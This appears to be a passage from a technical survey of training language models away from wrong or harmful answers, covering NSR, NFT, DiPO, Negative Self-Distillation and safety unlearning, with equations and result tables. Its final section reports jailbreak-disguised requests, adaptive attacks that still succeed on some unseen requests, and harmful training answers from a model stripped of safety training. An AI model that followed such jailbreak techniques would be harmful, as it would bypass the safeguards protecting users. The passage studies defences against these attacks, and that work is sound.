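If A and B are right and C and D are wrong in the four-answer example, and each answer has one logit, the expected NSR update is +0.16 for A, +0.08 for B, −0.18 for C and −0.06 for D. D's logit falls even though nobody listed D in advance, because the marker marks D wrong whenever the model writes it.

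### Accuracy over one attempt and over many

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on 7,500 problems, with eight solutions per problem in each round. They compared NSR with PPO and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each solution against the others for the same problem. They measured Pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. MATH is a large set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 and AMC23 are small sets from two contests.

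| | MATH: Pass@1 | MATH: Pass@256 | AIME 2025: Pass@1 | AIME 2025: Pass@256 | AMC23: Pass@1 | AMC23: Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
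| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

NSR nearly matched PPO and GRPO on the first attempt without reinforcing correct solutions. Given 256 attempts per problem, it still solved every MATH and AMC23 problem that the original model could solve, while PSR failed on some of them. The contest results call for caution because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, and NSR's lead over GRPO at 256 attempts is one problem on each.

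The method in the last row gives right solutions a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues designed it to balance accuracy and variety. They found that NSR alone got noticeably worse after hundreds of steps, while the weighted version did not.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested NSR on three models and got weaker results. On a similar mathematics model, NSR only matched DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, over 32 attempts. On a model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger one, training on only correct or only incorrect solutions did harm. Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, made no steady progress with NSR and eventually produced garbled characters. Fresh negatives therefore slow the collapse seen with gradient ascent but do not always prevent it.

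### Why two equivalent losses behave differently

A model's probabilities sum to one, so the total for wrong answers is one minus the total for right answers. The NSR and PSR losses therefore differ only by a constant, and they have the same gradient when the averages are computed exactly.

The differences that Zhu and colleagues found must then come from how training approximates the exact gradient. One likely source is sampling noise. On a problem that the model always solves, PSR still makes the sampled solutions more probable and equally good ones less probable. These changes cancel on average, but over many steps they can concentrate probability on a few solutions. NSR makes no update on such a problem. Training also reused each batch for several updates, so the later updates used slightly outdated samples.

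*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this explanation. Training only on problems with no observed success raised Pass@256 on difficult tests above the original model's. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered Pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. Part of NSR's advantage may come from the choice of training problems rather than from special information in wrong answers.

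### NFT: dividing the old policy in two

Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, turns learning from wrong answers into ordinary supervised training. The derivation for one prompt takes four steps:

1. Let $r$ be the old policy's success rate. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{right}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ be its distributions over right and wrong answers. Every answer is one or the other, so

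$$\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y) = r\,\pi_{\mathrm{right}}(y) + (1 - r)\,\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}(y)$$

2. The new model, $\pi$, should end up equal to $\pi_{\mathrm{right}}$. Putting $\pi$ in its place and solving for the other part gives the implicit negative policy:

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y) - r\,\pi(y)}{1 - r}$$

3. Training fits this policy to the wrong answers by minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}}[\log \hat\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}(y)]$. Only $\pi$ can change, so raising $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ on a wrong answer means lowering $\pi$ there.
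4. If the fit is perfect, $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}} = \pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}$, and by the identity in step 1, $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{right}}$.

This is the same target that PMPO reaches by subtraction when its $\beta$ is one over the failure rate. In the four-answer example $r$ is 0.6, $\pi_{\mathrm{right}}$ gives A 0.67 and B 0.33, and $\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ gives C 0.75 and D 0.25. The table lists probabilities in the order A, B, C, D:

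| Model being trained | Implicit negative policy | Loss on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 (start) | 0.40, 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.48 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.05, 0.525, 0.175 | 0.92 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0 (target) | 0, 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0 | −0.20, 0.20, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56 |

The last row shows a gap in the theorem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues state that training on wrong answers alone leads to $\pi_{\mathrm{right}}$, but a model that favours A too much has the same loss. Its implicit negative policy gives A a negative probability, which is impossible in a real distribution, but this doesn't affect the loss because the loss is computed only on wrong answers and A is not one. Training on wrong answers therefore pushes the probabilities of C and D to zero without determining how the remaining probability is split between A and B. The full NFT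 loss determines the split by adding ordinary supervised training on right answers.

NFT also avoids the runaway steps of gradient ascent, because its push against a wrong answer weakens as the answer becomes less likely. If $R$ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, the push on its log-probability is proportional to $rR/(1 - rR)$. In the example, this is 1.5 at the start, 0.43 when the probability has halved and 0.06 when it has fallen to a tenth. If the answer instead becomes more likely, the loss becomes infinite when $R$ reaches $1/r$. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore cap the penalty on wrong answers that are becoming more likely, and found that a looser cap hurt accuracy.

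The version used in practice applies the loss to each token, using the success rate for the whole problem. This is an approximation, because the identity in step 1 holds for a single token only if the success rate is measured from that point in the solution onwards, and that rate changes as the solution goes right or wrong.

### The link to GRPO, and the results

GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate $r$ of 0.6, a right answer scores 0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. NFT gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of $r/(1-r) = 1.5$. Multiplying both by a prompt weight of $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$ gives 0.82 and 1.22, the same sizes as GRPO's scores. With this prompt weight, the two methods have the same gradient as long as the samples come from the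 current model. They differ once the policy has changed since the samples were drawn. GRPO stops using a wrong answer's token after its probability has fallen by a set fraction, while NFT gradually reduces the token's effect on the gradient.

The formula also shows that GRPO already gives each wrong answer more weight than each right one when mistakes are rare. At a success rate of 0.9, a wrong answer scores −3 and a right one 0.33.

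Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 17,000 problems. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is the same procedure with the wrong answers thrown away. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests:

| | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| RFT | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO, repeated with new samples | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
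| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT matched DAPO, as the theory suggests. On the larger model, training on right answers alone (RFT) produced about 80 percent of the gain, which leaves about 20 percent for the wrong answers. Their true share may be smaller, because NFT also gave harder problems more weight, which itself improved results, and RFT did not.

### The "Via Negativa" argument

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, uses NSR, D2O, NPO and KTO to argue that models learn prohibitions more reliably than preferences. The paper contains no new experiments. Cheng argues that people choosing the better of two answers weigh accuracy, tone, detail and other qualities, and that the right balance depends on who is asking and why. A single choice cannot convey all this, so a model learns surface features that go with approval, such as agreeing with the user. In Cheng's view, more comparisons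 do not help, because each one lacks the same information.

Prohibitions, by contrast, are supposed to be finite in number, separate and checkable, as with the yes-or-no question of whether an answer contains malware. Adding a prohibition never readmits an answer, so the permitted set can only shrink. Cheng argues that after enough prohibitions, whatever remains is acceptable, and compares this with Karl Popper's account of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirmations proves it. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone still need positive examples.

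The argument's weak point is that a shrinking set of allowed answers need not become an acceptable one. A finite list of prohibitions can leave infinitely many useless answers, including gibberish. Prohibitions can also depend on context, since the same chemical fact may belong in a safety leaflet or a plan for an attack. Training data also contain examples rather than prohibitions, and penalising C does not by itself teach a model to avoid D.

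The methods Cheng cites give less support than the paper suggests. D2O kept only 40 percent of its reduction in harm without its generated anchors, NPO needed a retain loss for larger forgetting tasks, and KTO also uses desirable answers. NSR is a particularly poor example, because with a perfect marker "wrong" just means "not right", so the exact gradients of the two losses are the same.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025) give better evidence for Cheng in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they subtracted each option's log-probability under the second copy from its log-probability under the first, then picked the option with the largest difference. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 6,615 right answers raised its accuracy from 60 to 66 percent,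 and adding the second copy raised it to 81 percent. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added almost 15 points. The method worked nearly as well when the first copy had no fine-tuning.

Plausible mistakes helped most, but using unrelated sentences as the "wrong answers" still raised accuracy to 70 percent, so some of the gain does not come from learning which answers are wrong. The second copy also learns to imitate mistakes, and the pair can choose among given options but cannot easily write text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about lowering the probability of wrong answers in a working model.

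### Useful steps in wrong answers

Long solutions often go wrong in one place and are sound elsewhere. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers, written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The trained model scored 41.7 percent on the AIME 2024 contest, compared with 10.0 percent for the standard instruction-following version. Training on the same number of correct solutions gave 52.8 percent. Wrong solutions evidently contain much that is worth learning, including the habit of checking and correcting one's work.

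The paper's own method divides wrong solutions into steps and has two other models judge each one. The steps that both judges accepted contained 22 percent of the tokens, while one of them alone accepted 55 percent. Halving the penalty on the steps that both accepted raised the average over four tests from 67.4 to 68.5. The improvement is small, but in the same experiment, training on right solutions alone made the model worse than it was at the start, so the penalties themselves were useful.

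Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the harm in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each problem, they applied a single GRPO update and checked how much the probability of its right solutions changed. For some problems it barely rose or fell, and removing the penalties on wrong solutions made it rise much more. The wrong solutions to these problems were often nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format. Yet training without penalties lowered average accuracy by 1.3 percent. Deng and colleagues instead weaken the penalty on tokens that closely resemble parts of right solutions. Negative Self-Distillation also works at the level of tokens.

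The best mixtures of positive and negative feedback in these studies give more weight to mistakes. Tang and colleagues got their best results by weighting wrong solutions twice as heavily as right ones, and Zhu and colleagues weighted them ten times as heavily. These results favour a modest version of Cheng's thesis, in which developers penalise mistakes strongly but keep some positive examples to stabilise training.

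### When no program can mark the answer

Developers have no answer key for harmfulness, so they must rely on people or another model to judge it. These judgements can differ widely on the same dataset, as the estimates for PKU-SafeRLHF show. Zhu and colleagues note a further problem with reward models. Training usually subtracts the batch's average score, so the same answer can count as positive in a bad batch and negative in a good one. As with PMPO's rankings, training still raises the probability of the least harmful answers in a group where every answer is harmful.

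*EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this relative labelling to open-ended medical questions, counting an answer as negative if it scored below its group's average. On one of the paper's two datasets, a model judge scored training on positives alone at 0.78, GRPO at 0.65 and training on negatives alone at 0.54, but negatives alone did best on similarity to a reference answer. *EAPO* recommends weighting negatives five times as heavily as positives, but its main comparison of weights reports only the similarity scores, which favour negatives.

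Even with a perfect detector of harm, training against harmful answers would differ from training against wrong solutions, because a harmless answer may still be a needless refusal or nonsense, while any solution that is not wrong is right. NSR with such a detector would minimise the chance of harm. A model that refused everything would do that perfectly, so the loss also has to include some measure of usefulness.

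Preserving unlikely solutions, as NSR does, helps in mathematics because one right solution in 256 attempts counts as a success. The same variety may be a problem in safety, where a single harmful answer in 256 may count as a failure. A model that gives a harmful answer one percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of giving at least one in 256 independent attempts. High Pass@k is therefore no evidence that a method would make a model safe under repeated requests.

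Finally, models make mistakes in mathematics often enough for them to turn up in samples, but a safety-trained model may give harmful answers so rarely that NSR will almost never have any to penalise.

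## Moving away from a distribution token by token: DiPO and Negative Self-Distillation

NSR penalises every token of a wrong solution, because the marking program checks only the final answer. Token-level methods determine separately at each position which tokens to make less likely. Because the vocabulary is finite, they can also compute an exact average over all possible next tokens instead of estimating it from samples.

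### Unlikelihood training

The basic token penalty comes from work on repetition, a common fault of language models in 2019. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a second term to ordinary training. For each token $c$ on a list of negative candidates, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\log\big(1 - \pi(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient with respect to the token's logit equals $\pi(c)$, so the gradient shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

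The penalty raises the logit of every other token $v$ by $\pi(c)\,\pi(v)/(1 - \pi(c))$. If the penalty has the same weight as the ordinary loss and $\pi(c)$ is above one half, together they raise the logits of even tokens unrelated to the context. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) gives this as a reason the token-level version works poorly.

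Welleck and colleagues tested two versions on Wikipedia articles. The token-level version penalised words that had already appeared in the training text. The sequence-level version had the model write its own continuations and penalised words in phrases that it repeated. The table shows results when the model always chose its most probable next word. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better:

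| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates. Its negatives are on-policy, and the program finds them by searching a finished continuation.

### DiPO: building both distributions from the logits

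Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, apply a token-level objective to unlearning. NPO has no preferred answer, and supplying one is hard. A stock reply such as "I don't know" spreads to questions the model should still answer, while better replacements require a helper model or knowledge of the subject. Their method, DiPO, makes a preferred and a dispreferred distribution for each next token out of the model's own logits, $z$:

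1. Select the most probable tokens, at least 5 percent of the vocabulary. A "memory vector" $m$ keeps their logits and has zeros everywhere else.
2. Add the vector to get a memory-enhancing distribution, $\pi_m = \mathrm{softmax}(z + \alpha m)$.
3. Subtract it to get a forgetting distribution, $\pi_f = \mathrm{softmax}(z - \alpha m)$.

Suppose the model must complete "She was born in" and has four candidates. With the top two selected and $\alpha = 0.5$, the distributions are:

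| | Kuwait | Egypt | Peru | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Current model | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Memory-enhancing | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forgetting | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The forgetting distribution still ranks Kuwait first, so it makes the model less certain without supplying a different answer. Training recomputes both distributions from the current model, so the flattening can accumulate. The construction assumes that the top logits are positive, since subtracting a share of a negative logit would make its token more probable.

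The loss compares distributions along a whole answer $y$ from the dataset by adding up the KL divergences at each position:

$$D(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

With $\pi_w$ as the preferred distribution and $\pi_l$ as the dispreferred one, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{DiPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[D(\pi_l, \pi) - D(\pi_w, \pi)\big] + \beta\big[D(\pi_w, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D(\pi_l, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big]$$

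The first bracket grows as the policy moves towards $\pi_w$ and away from $\pi_l$. The second is an offset treated as a constant during training. On data to forget, $\pi_w$ is the forgetting distribution and $\pi_l$ is the memory-enhancing one, and the two are swapped on data to keep.

Expanding the divergences gives a shorter form of the expression inside the sigmoid, which Qin and colleagues do not write out:

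$$\beta \sum_t \left(\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_l}\left[\log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}\right]\right)$$

This is D2O's margin, except that it uses distributions over the next token instead of over answers, and computes averages exactly instead of estimating them from samples. Its gradient changes each logit in proportion to $\pi_w - \pi_l$, which in the example is −0.42 for Kuwait, +0.15 for Egypt, +0.20 for Peru and +0.07 for Japan. However, the text before each position comes from one dataset answer, so DiPO is distribution-level for the next token but instance-level for the text before it.

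### DiPO against NPO

Qin and colleagues used the TOFU benchmark and the same Llama-2 model as the NPO experiments. These are the results for forgetting 10 percent of the authors, at the epoch with the best forget quality and at the last of ten epochs. The original model's utility was 0.62.

| Method | Best epoch: forget quality | Best epoch: utility | Last epoch: forget quality | Last epoch: utility |
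|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.0005 | 0.00 |
| DPO towards "I don't know", with a retain loss | 0.0000005 | 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 0.00 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| DiPO | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The figure of 0.86 appears in one table as a five-seed average and in another as the best seed's result, so 0.84 is safer to quote. Forget quality is a p-value, so it doesn't measure how much a model has forgotten, and NPO with a retain loss also passes the 0.05 threshold. DiPO's clearer advantage is that its score barely falls by the last epoch, so developers don't have to stop training at the right moment.

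The ablations are harder to interpret. When Qin and colleagues replaced DiPO's retain loss with ordinary training on the data to keep, utility rose to 0.65 but forget quality fell to 0.00003. The ordinary loss may have overwhelmed the forget loss, whose gradient is multiplied by $\beta = 0.05$. When they removed the retain loss, raised $\beta$ and lowered the learning rate, DiPO reached a forget quality of about 0.51 and kept a utility of about 0.18, while NPO's utility collapsed.

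On the news articles in MUSE, DiPO preserved useful knowledge well, but it also preserved much of what it was supposed to remove:

| | Verbatim recall of unwanted articles | Knowledge of unwanted articles | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 53.8 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| DiPO | 31.7 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

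Qin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also still tell which articles were in the training data. DiPO flattens predictions at every position, including those where the next word is harmless. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) flattens only the probabilities of the most likely next words, and only at the first few positions of an answer.

### Negative Self-Distillation: a careless copy of the model

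A prompt can also produce an undesired distribution. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) compared each token's probability with its probability under a prompt that encouraged biased text, and used the difference to steer generation without retraining. (D2O's safety instructions do the reverse, producing answers to move towards.)

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, turned this kind of comparison into a training method, NSD, for mathematical reasoning. It needs no correct answers and no stronger model. For each problem, training proceeds as follows:

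1. The model being trained, called the student, writes a solution.
2. The same model reads the problem and the solution, then writes a short instruction that begins "You are a student who". The instruction describes a bad habit, recommends a tempting shortcut and forbids the check that would expose the mistake.
3. Two frozen copies of the original model give a probability to each token of the student's solution. The reference model sees only the problem, and the negative teacher also sees the instruction.
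4. Training penalises the tokens that the instruction made more probable.

The gate measures how much more probable the instruction made the token $y_t$:

$$G_t = \max\big(0,\; \pi_{\mathrm{neg}}(y_t) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)\big)$$

It multiplies an unlikelihood loss that has passed through a sigmoid:

$$G_t \cdot \sigma\big(-\log(1 - \pi(y_t))\big) = \frac{G_t}{2 - \pi(y_t)}$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 under the negative teacher and 0.2 under both the reference model and the student. The gate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the penalty is 0.3/1.8 = 0.167. If the student's probability fell to zero, the penalty would still be 0.15. Only the penalty's slope affects training, and here it gives the token's logit a downward push of 0.015.

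The last part of the loss is meant to keep the student near the reference model:

$$\alpha\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

Pei and colleagues describe this as an estimate of the forward KL divergence from a single sampled token. For a token drawn from the student, the correct weight would be $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, but the formula uses only $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the formula is applied as written, with the sample held fixed, its expected gradient raises $\sum_v \pi(v)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)$, which is largest when the student always picks the reference model's most probable token. The term still counteracts the penalty on tokens that were probable to begin with. Without it, the student's divergence from the reference model swung sharply and training collapsed at around step 120.

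### Why most tokens need protection

A careless solution consists largely of the same commas, articles and equals signs as a careful one. The negative teacher therefore gives high probabilities to ordinary language too. The table compares the push on three tokens under plain unlikelihood and under NSD's gated penalty, leaving out the KL term:

| Token | Negative teacher | Reference and student | Gate | Plain unlikelihood | NSD |
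|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless step | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| Sound step | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Space between words | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

Plain unlikelihood pushes the space down hardest, shifting probability to tokens that are almost certainly wrong there. A long solution has hundreds of such positions, so the model soon loses the ability to produce correct grammar and notation. The gate removes most of this pressure because the instruction hardly changes how probable a space is. The sigmoid weakens the rest, since its push is greatest at a student probability of two thirds and falls to zero at 1. This also leaves mistakes mostly uncorrected when the model is nearly certain of them, a drawback that NSD shares with NSR.

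The gate is an imperfect filter. Pei and colleagues found that its average value on "style" tokens, such as punctuation and connecting words, was still 2.6 to 3.5 times its average on "task" tokens, such as digits and operators, depending on the kind of negative prompt. The corresponding ratio for imitating a teacher that has seen the correct solution was 5.4. They report no training run without the gate.

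Pang, Xu and Teng (2026), in *Tiny Evidence Region Localization with Selective Contrastive On-Policy Self-Distillation*, did run that kind of comparison, on questions about small details in images. Their positive teacher sees an enlarged crop of the relevant region. Their negative teacher sees the picture with that region blurred. The student moves towards the first teacher at every token. It moves away from the second only where the teachers clearly disagree and the student does not yet favour the positive one by a set margin. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

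| | 0.8B model | 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.09 | 67.28 |
| Positive teacher only | 60.77 | 66.61 |
| Negative teacher at every token | 59.31 | 69.08 |
| Negative teacher at selected tokens | 64.06 | 72.20 |

Pushing away at every token harmed the smaller model but helped the larger one, so it doesn't always do harm when a positive teacher is also present. Selecting tokens helps partly because it means pushing at fewer positions. On three of the benchmarks, the 2B model's score rose from 59.93 to 66.31 with selected tokens, and to 63.92 with the same number of tokens chosen at random.

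The choice of negative teacher also affects the results. *CV-OPD* (2026), a similar method for images, averaged 76.81 percent without a negative teacher and 78.22 percent with its own choice of crop for the negative teacher. When the negative teacher was instead given a crop right next to the relevant region, the average was 76.40 percent, slightly worse than with no negative teacher. Such a crop may still contain part of the answer, so moving away from that teacher's predictions can also mean moving away from correct ones.

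### What NSD gained, and from what

Pei and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the MATH problems without their answers. They compared NSD with three methods. OPSD trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution. Intuitor rewards the model for confidence, and TTRL treats the most common answer among several attempts as correct. The table gives the average change over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

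| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | +1.1 (−0.3 to 2.4) | +1.0 (−0.3 to 2.4) | +0.3 (−1.3 to 1.9) |
| Intuitor | −0.5 (−1.8 to 0.8) | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.1) | +1.9 (0.2 to 3.4) |
| TTRL | +0.3 (−1.0 to 1.5) | +0.2 (−1.2 to 1.7) | −0.1 (−1.4 to 1.3) |
| NSD | +2.3 (0.7 to 4.0) | +7.5 (5.4 to 9.5) | +6.0 (4.0 to 7.9) |

For the two larger models, NSD's intervals lie entirely above those of every other method. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts also rose, by 7.2, 8.3 and 9.7 points. NSD needs one solution per problem at each step, while Intuitor and TTRL need eight.

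These gains were measured in Qwen3's "non-thinking" mode, in which the model answers without reasoning at length first. Before NSD training, the 4B model already scored 75.8 percent on AIME 2024 in thinking mode, compared with 23.8 percent in non-thinking mode. NSD's average gain in thinking mode was 3.0 points, and more than half of that came from one benchmark, OlympiadBench.

The model may therefore have learned mainly to check its work, which it already did in the other mode. On three contests, phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per answer after NSD, but fell to 2.2 after OPSD and 0.8 after Intuitor.

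The importance of the careless persona is less clear. In one variant, the negative teacher received no instruction, only an irrelevant Wikipedia passage presented as useful context. Pei and colleagues found this competitive with the standard version. When they used the NSD loss as a reward signal instead of differentiating it directly, the Wikipedia version had the highest average gain across four benchmarks at every model size (5.0, 5.9 and 5.8 points). Moving away from a distracted copy of the model evidently works about as well as moving away from a careless one. This also weakens their explanation that larger models gain more because they write better negative instructions.

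### DEFT: subtracting word counts

*DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a whole preference dataset in one list of numbers. For each token, it subtracts the frequency in the dispreferred answers from the frequency in the preferred ones, so tokens that are equally common in both cancel out. To calculate an example's "distribution reward", DEFT multiplies each difference by the token's average log-probability under the model and adds up the products. It keeps the 5 percent of examples with the lowest reward, on the theory that the model can learn most from them, and adds the reward to an existing loss such as DPO's with a very small weight. On HH-RLHF with Llama3-8B, this raised DPO's score, as measured by a separate reward model, from 57.72 to 61.60 and cut training from about 49 hours to just over three. On a version of the data with an extra answer from ChatGPT, the overall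 score rose from 70.61 to 72.67, but the harmlessness score fell from 74.23 to 71.45. Filtering alone gave an overall score of 72.41, so the token frequencies were useful mainly for selecting the data.

After training, the model used "sorry", "cannot" and "harmful" more often, and "Sure", "Yes" and "if" less often. *SafeSteer* (2026) likewise looks for tokens typical of refusals and restricts its safety training to a small set of them. Such words are good signs of a refusal in this kind of data, but a harmful answer can begin with an apology, and a harmless one can begin with "Sure".

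### What token probabilities miss about an answer

A frequency count barely distinguishes "mix bleach with ammonia" from "never mix bleach with ammonia" because they differ by only one word. DiPO and NSD avoid this mistake because their probabilities depend on everything earlier in the answer. However, they still act on one position at a time, and what makes an answer bad may not lie in any single position.

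One of Qin and colleagues' own examples shows the problem. The model was supposed to forget that a fictional author writes in English. After DiPO, it replied that her newest works are typically in Chinese, "unlike her earlier works written in English". Qin and colleagues present this as successful forgetting, although the reply still reveals that she wrote in English.

NSD can also penalise part of a solution that is sound overall. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 under the negative teacher, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 under the reference model. The negative teacher gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.015, less than a third of the reference model's 0.048, which is evidence that the solution is careful. NSD still penalises the first token, because the gate ignores the two tokens that are less probable under the negative teacher. Omissions are even harder for NSD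 to correct. If a solution is careless because it lacks a check, no token represents the missing step, so training can only make the argument less likely to end early.

One possible remedy, borrowed from sequence-level unlikelihood, is to generate the whole answer before choosing which tokens to penalise. That worked for repetition because a simple program can find repeated phrases in a finished text. But finding the harmful part of an answer usually requires labels from a person or another model, and NSD uses a prompted teacher to avoid needing such labels.

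## What happens to harmful answers that were never sampled

Every training set contains only finitely many undesired answers, so a method can move away from the rest only by generalising. In the four-answer example, if only C is labelled, PMPO's target removes C and rescales the other answers. This raises the probability of D, the harmful answer missing from the data, from 0.10 to 0.14.

A real model shares parameters across answers, so training it against C may also make D rarer if the model represents the two similarly. But it can also make D more likely. Researchers have observed both outcomes in experiments.

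### Unlearning that spreads to new questions

The most encouraging evidence comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, trained on a random 100 and tested on the other 100. Each training request came with a refusal written by GPT-4o and a harmful answer written by a version of Llama 3 stripped of its safety training. Their method, Safe Unlearning, adds up three losses:

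$$L = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\mathrm{harmful}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{harmful}} \mid x)}\right)\right] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_{\mathrm{refusal}} \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_{\mathrm{keep}} \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is NPO without its constant factor. The second is ordinary training on the refusals, and the third is ordinary training on 1,000 harmless dialogues. Comparing the full loss with the last two terms alone shows what the negatives add. The table gives results on the 100 unseen requests. Percentages are the share of answers that a classifier judged unsafe, and "disguised" means the request was inside one of ten hand-written jailbreak prompts, none of which appeared in training. Perplexities are for harmful answers to the unseen requests, so higher is better.

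| Training | Mistral-7B: direct | Mistral-7B: disguised | Mistral-7B: perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B: direct | Llama-3.1-8B: disguised | Llama-3.1-8B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues only | 67% | 74.2% | 1.84 | 25% | 67.8% | 1.71 |
| With refusals | 34% | 27.3% | 1.96 | 17% | 54.3% | 1.74 |
| With refusals and negatives | 1% | 1.7% | 763,000 | 0% | 0.8% | 589,000 |

Refusal training left the harmful answers about as probable as before, while training on the negatives made them extremely improbable. On the requests used in training, the harmful answers' final perplexities were 860,000 for Mistral and 1,730,000 for Llama, so the effect carried over almost in full to requests outside training. DPO also produced the effect. With a small $\beta$, it let through under half a percent of the disguised requests on both models. With a large $\beta$, it lowered the harmful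 answers' probability much less and let through 24.1 percent on Llama.

The same uncensored model wrote the harmful answers for training and for testing, so part of the increase in perplexity may reflect a move away from that model's style. The classifier results don't have this problem, because the trained models wrote the answers that were classified. Some attacks that adapt to the model's replies still worked, and the most effective one succeeded on 26 percent of unseen requests with Mistral and 15 percent with Llama.

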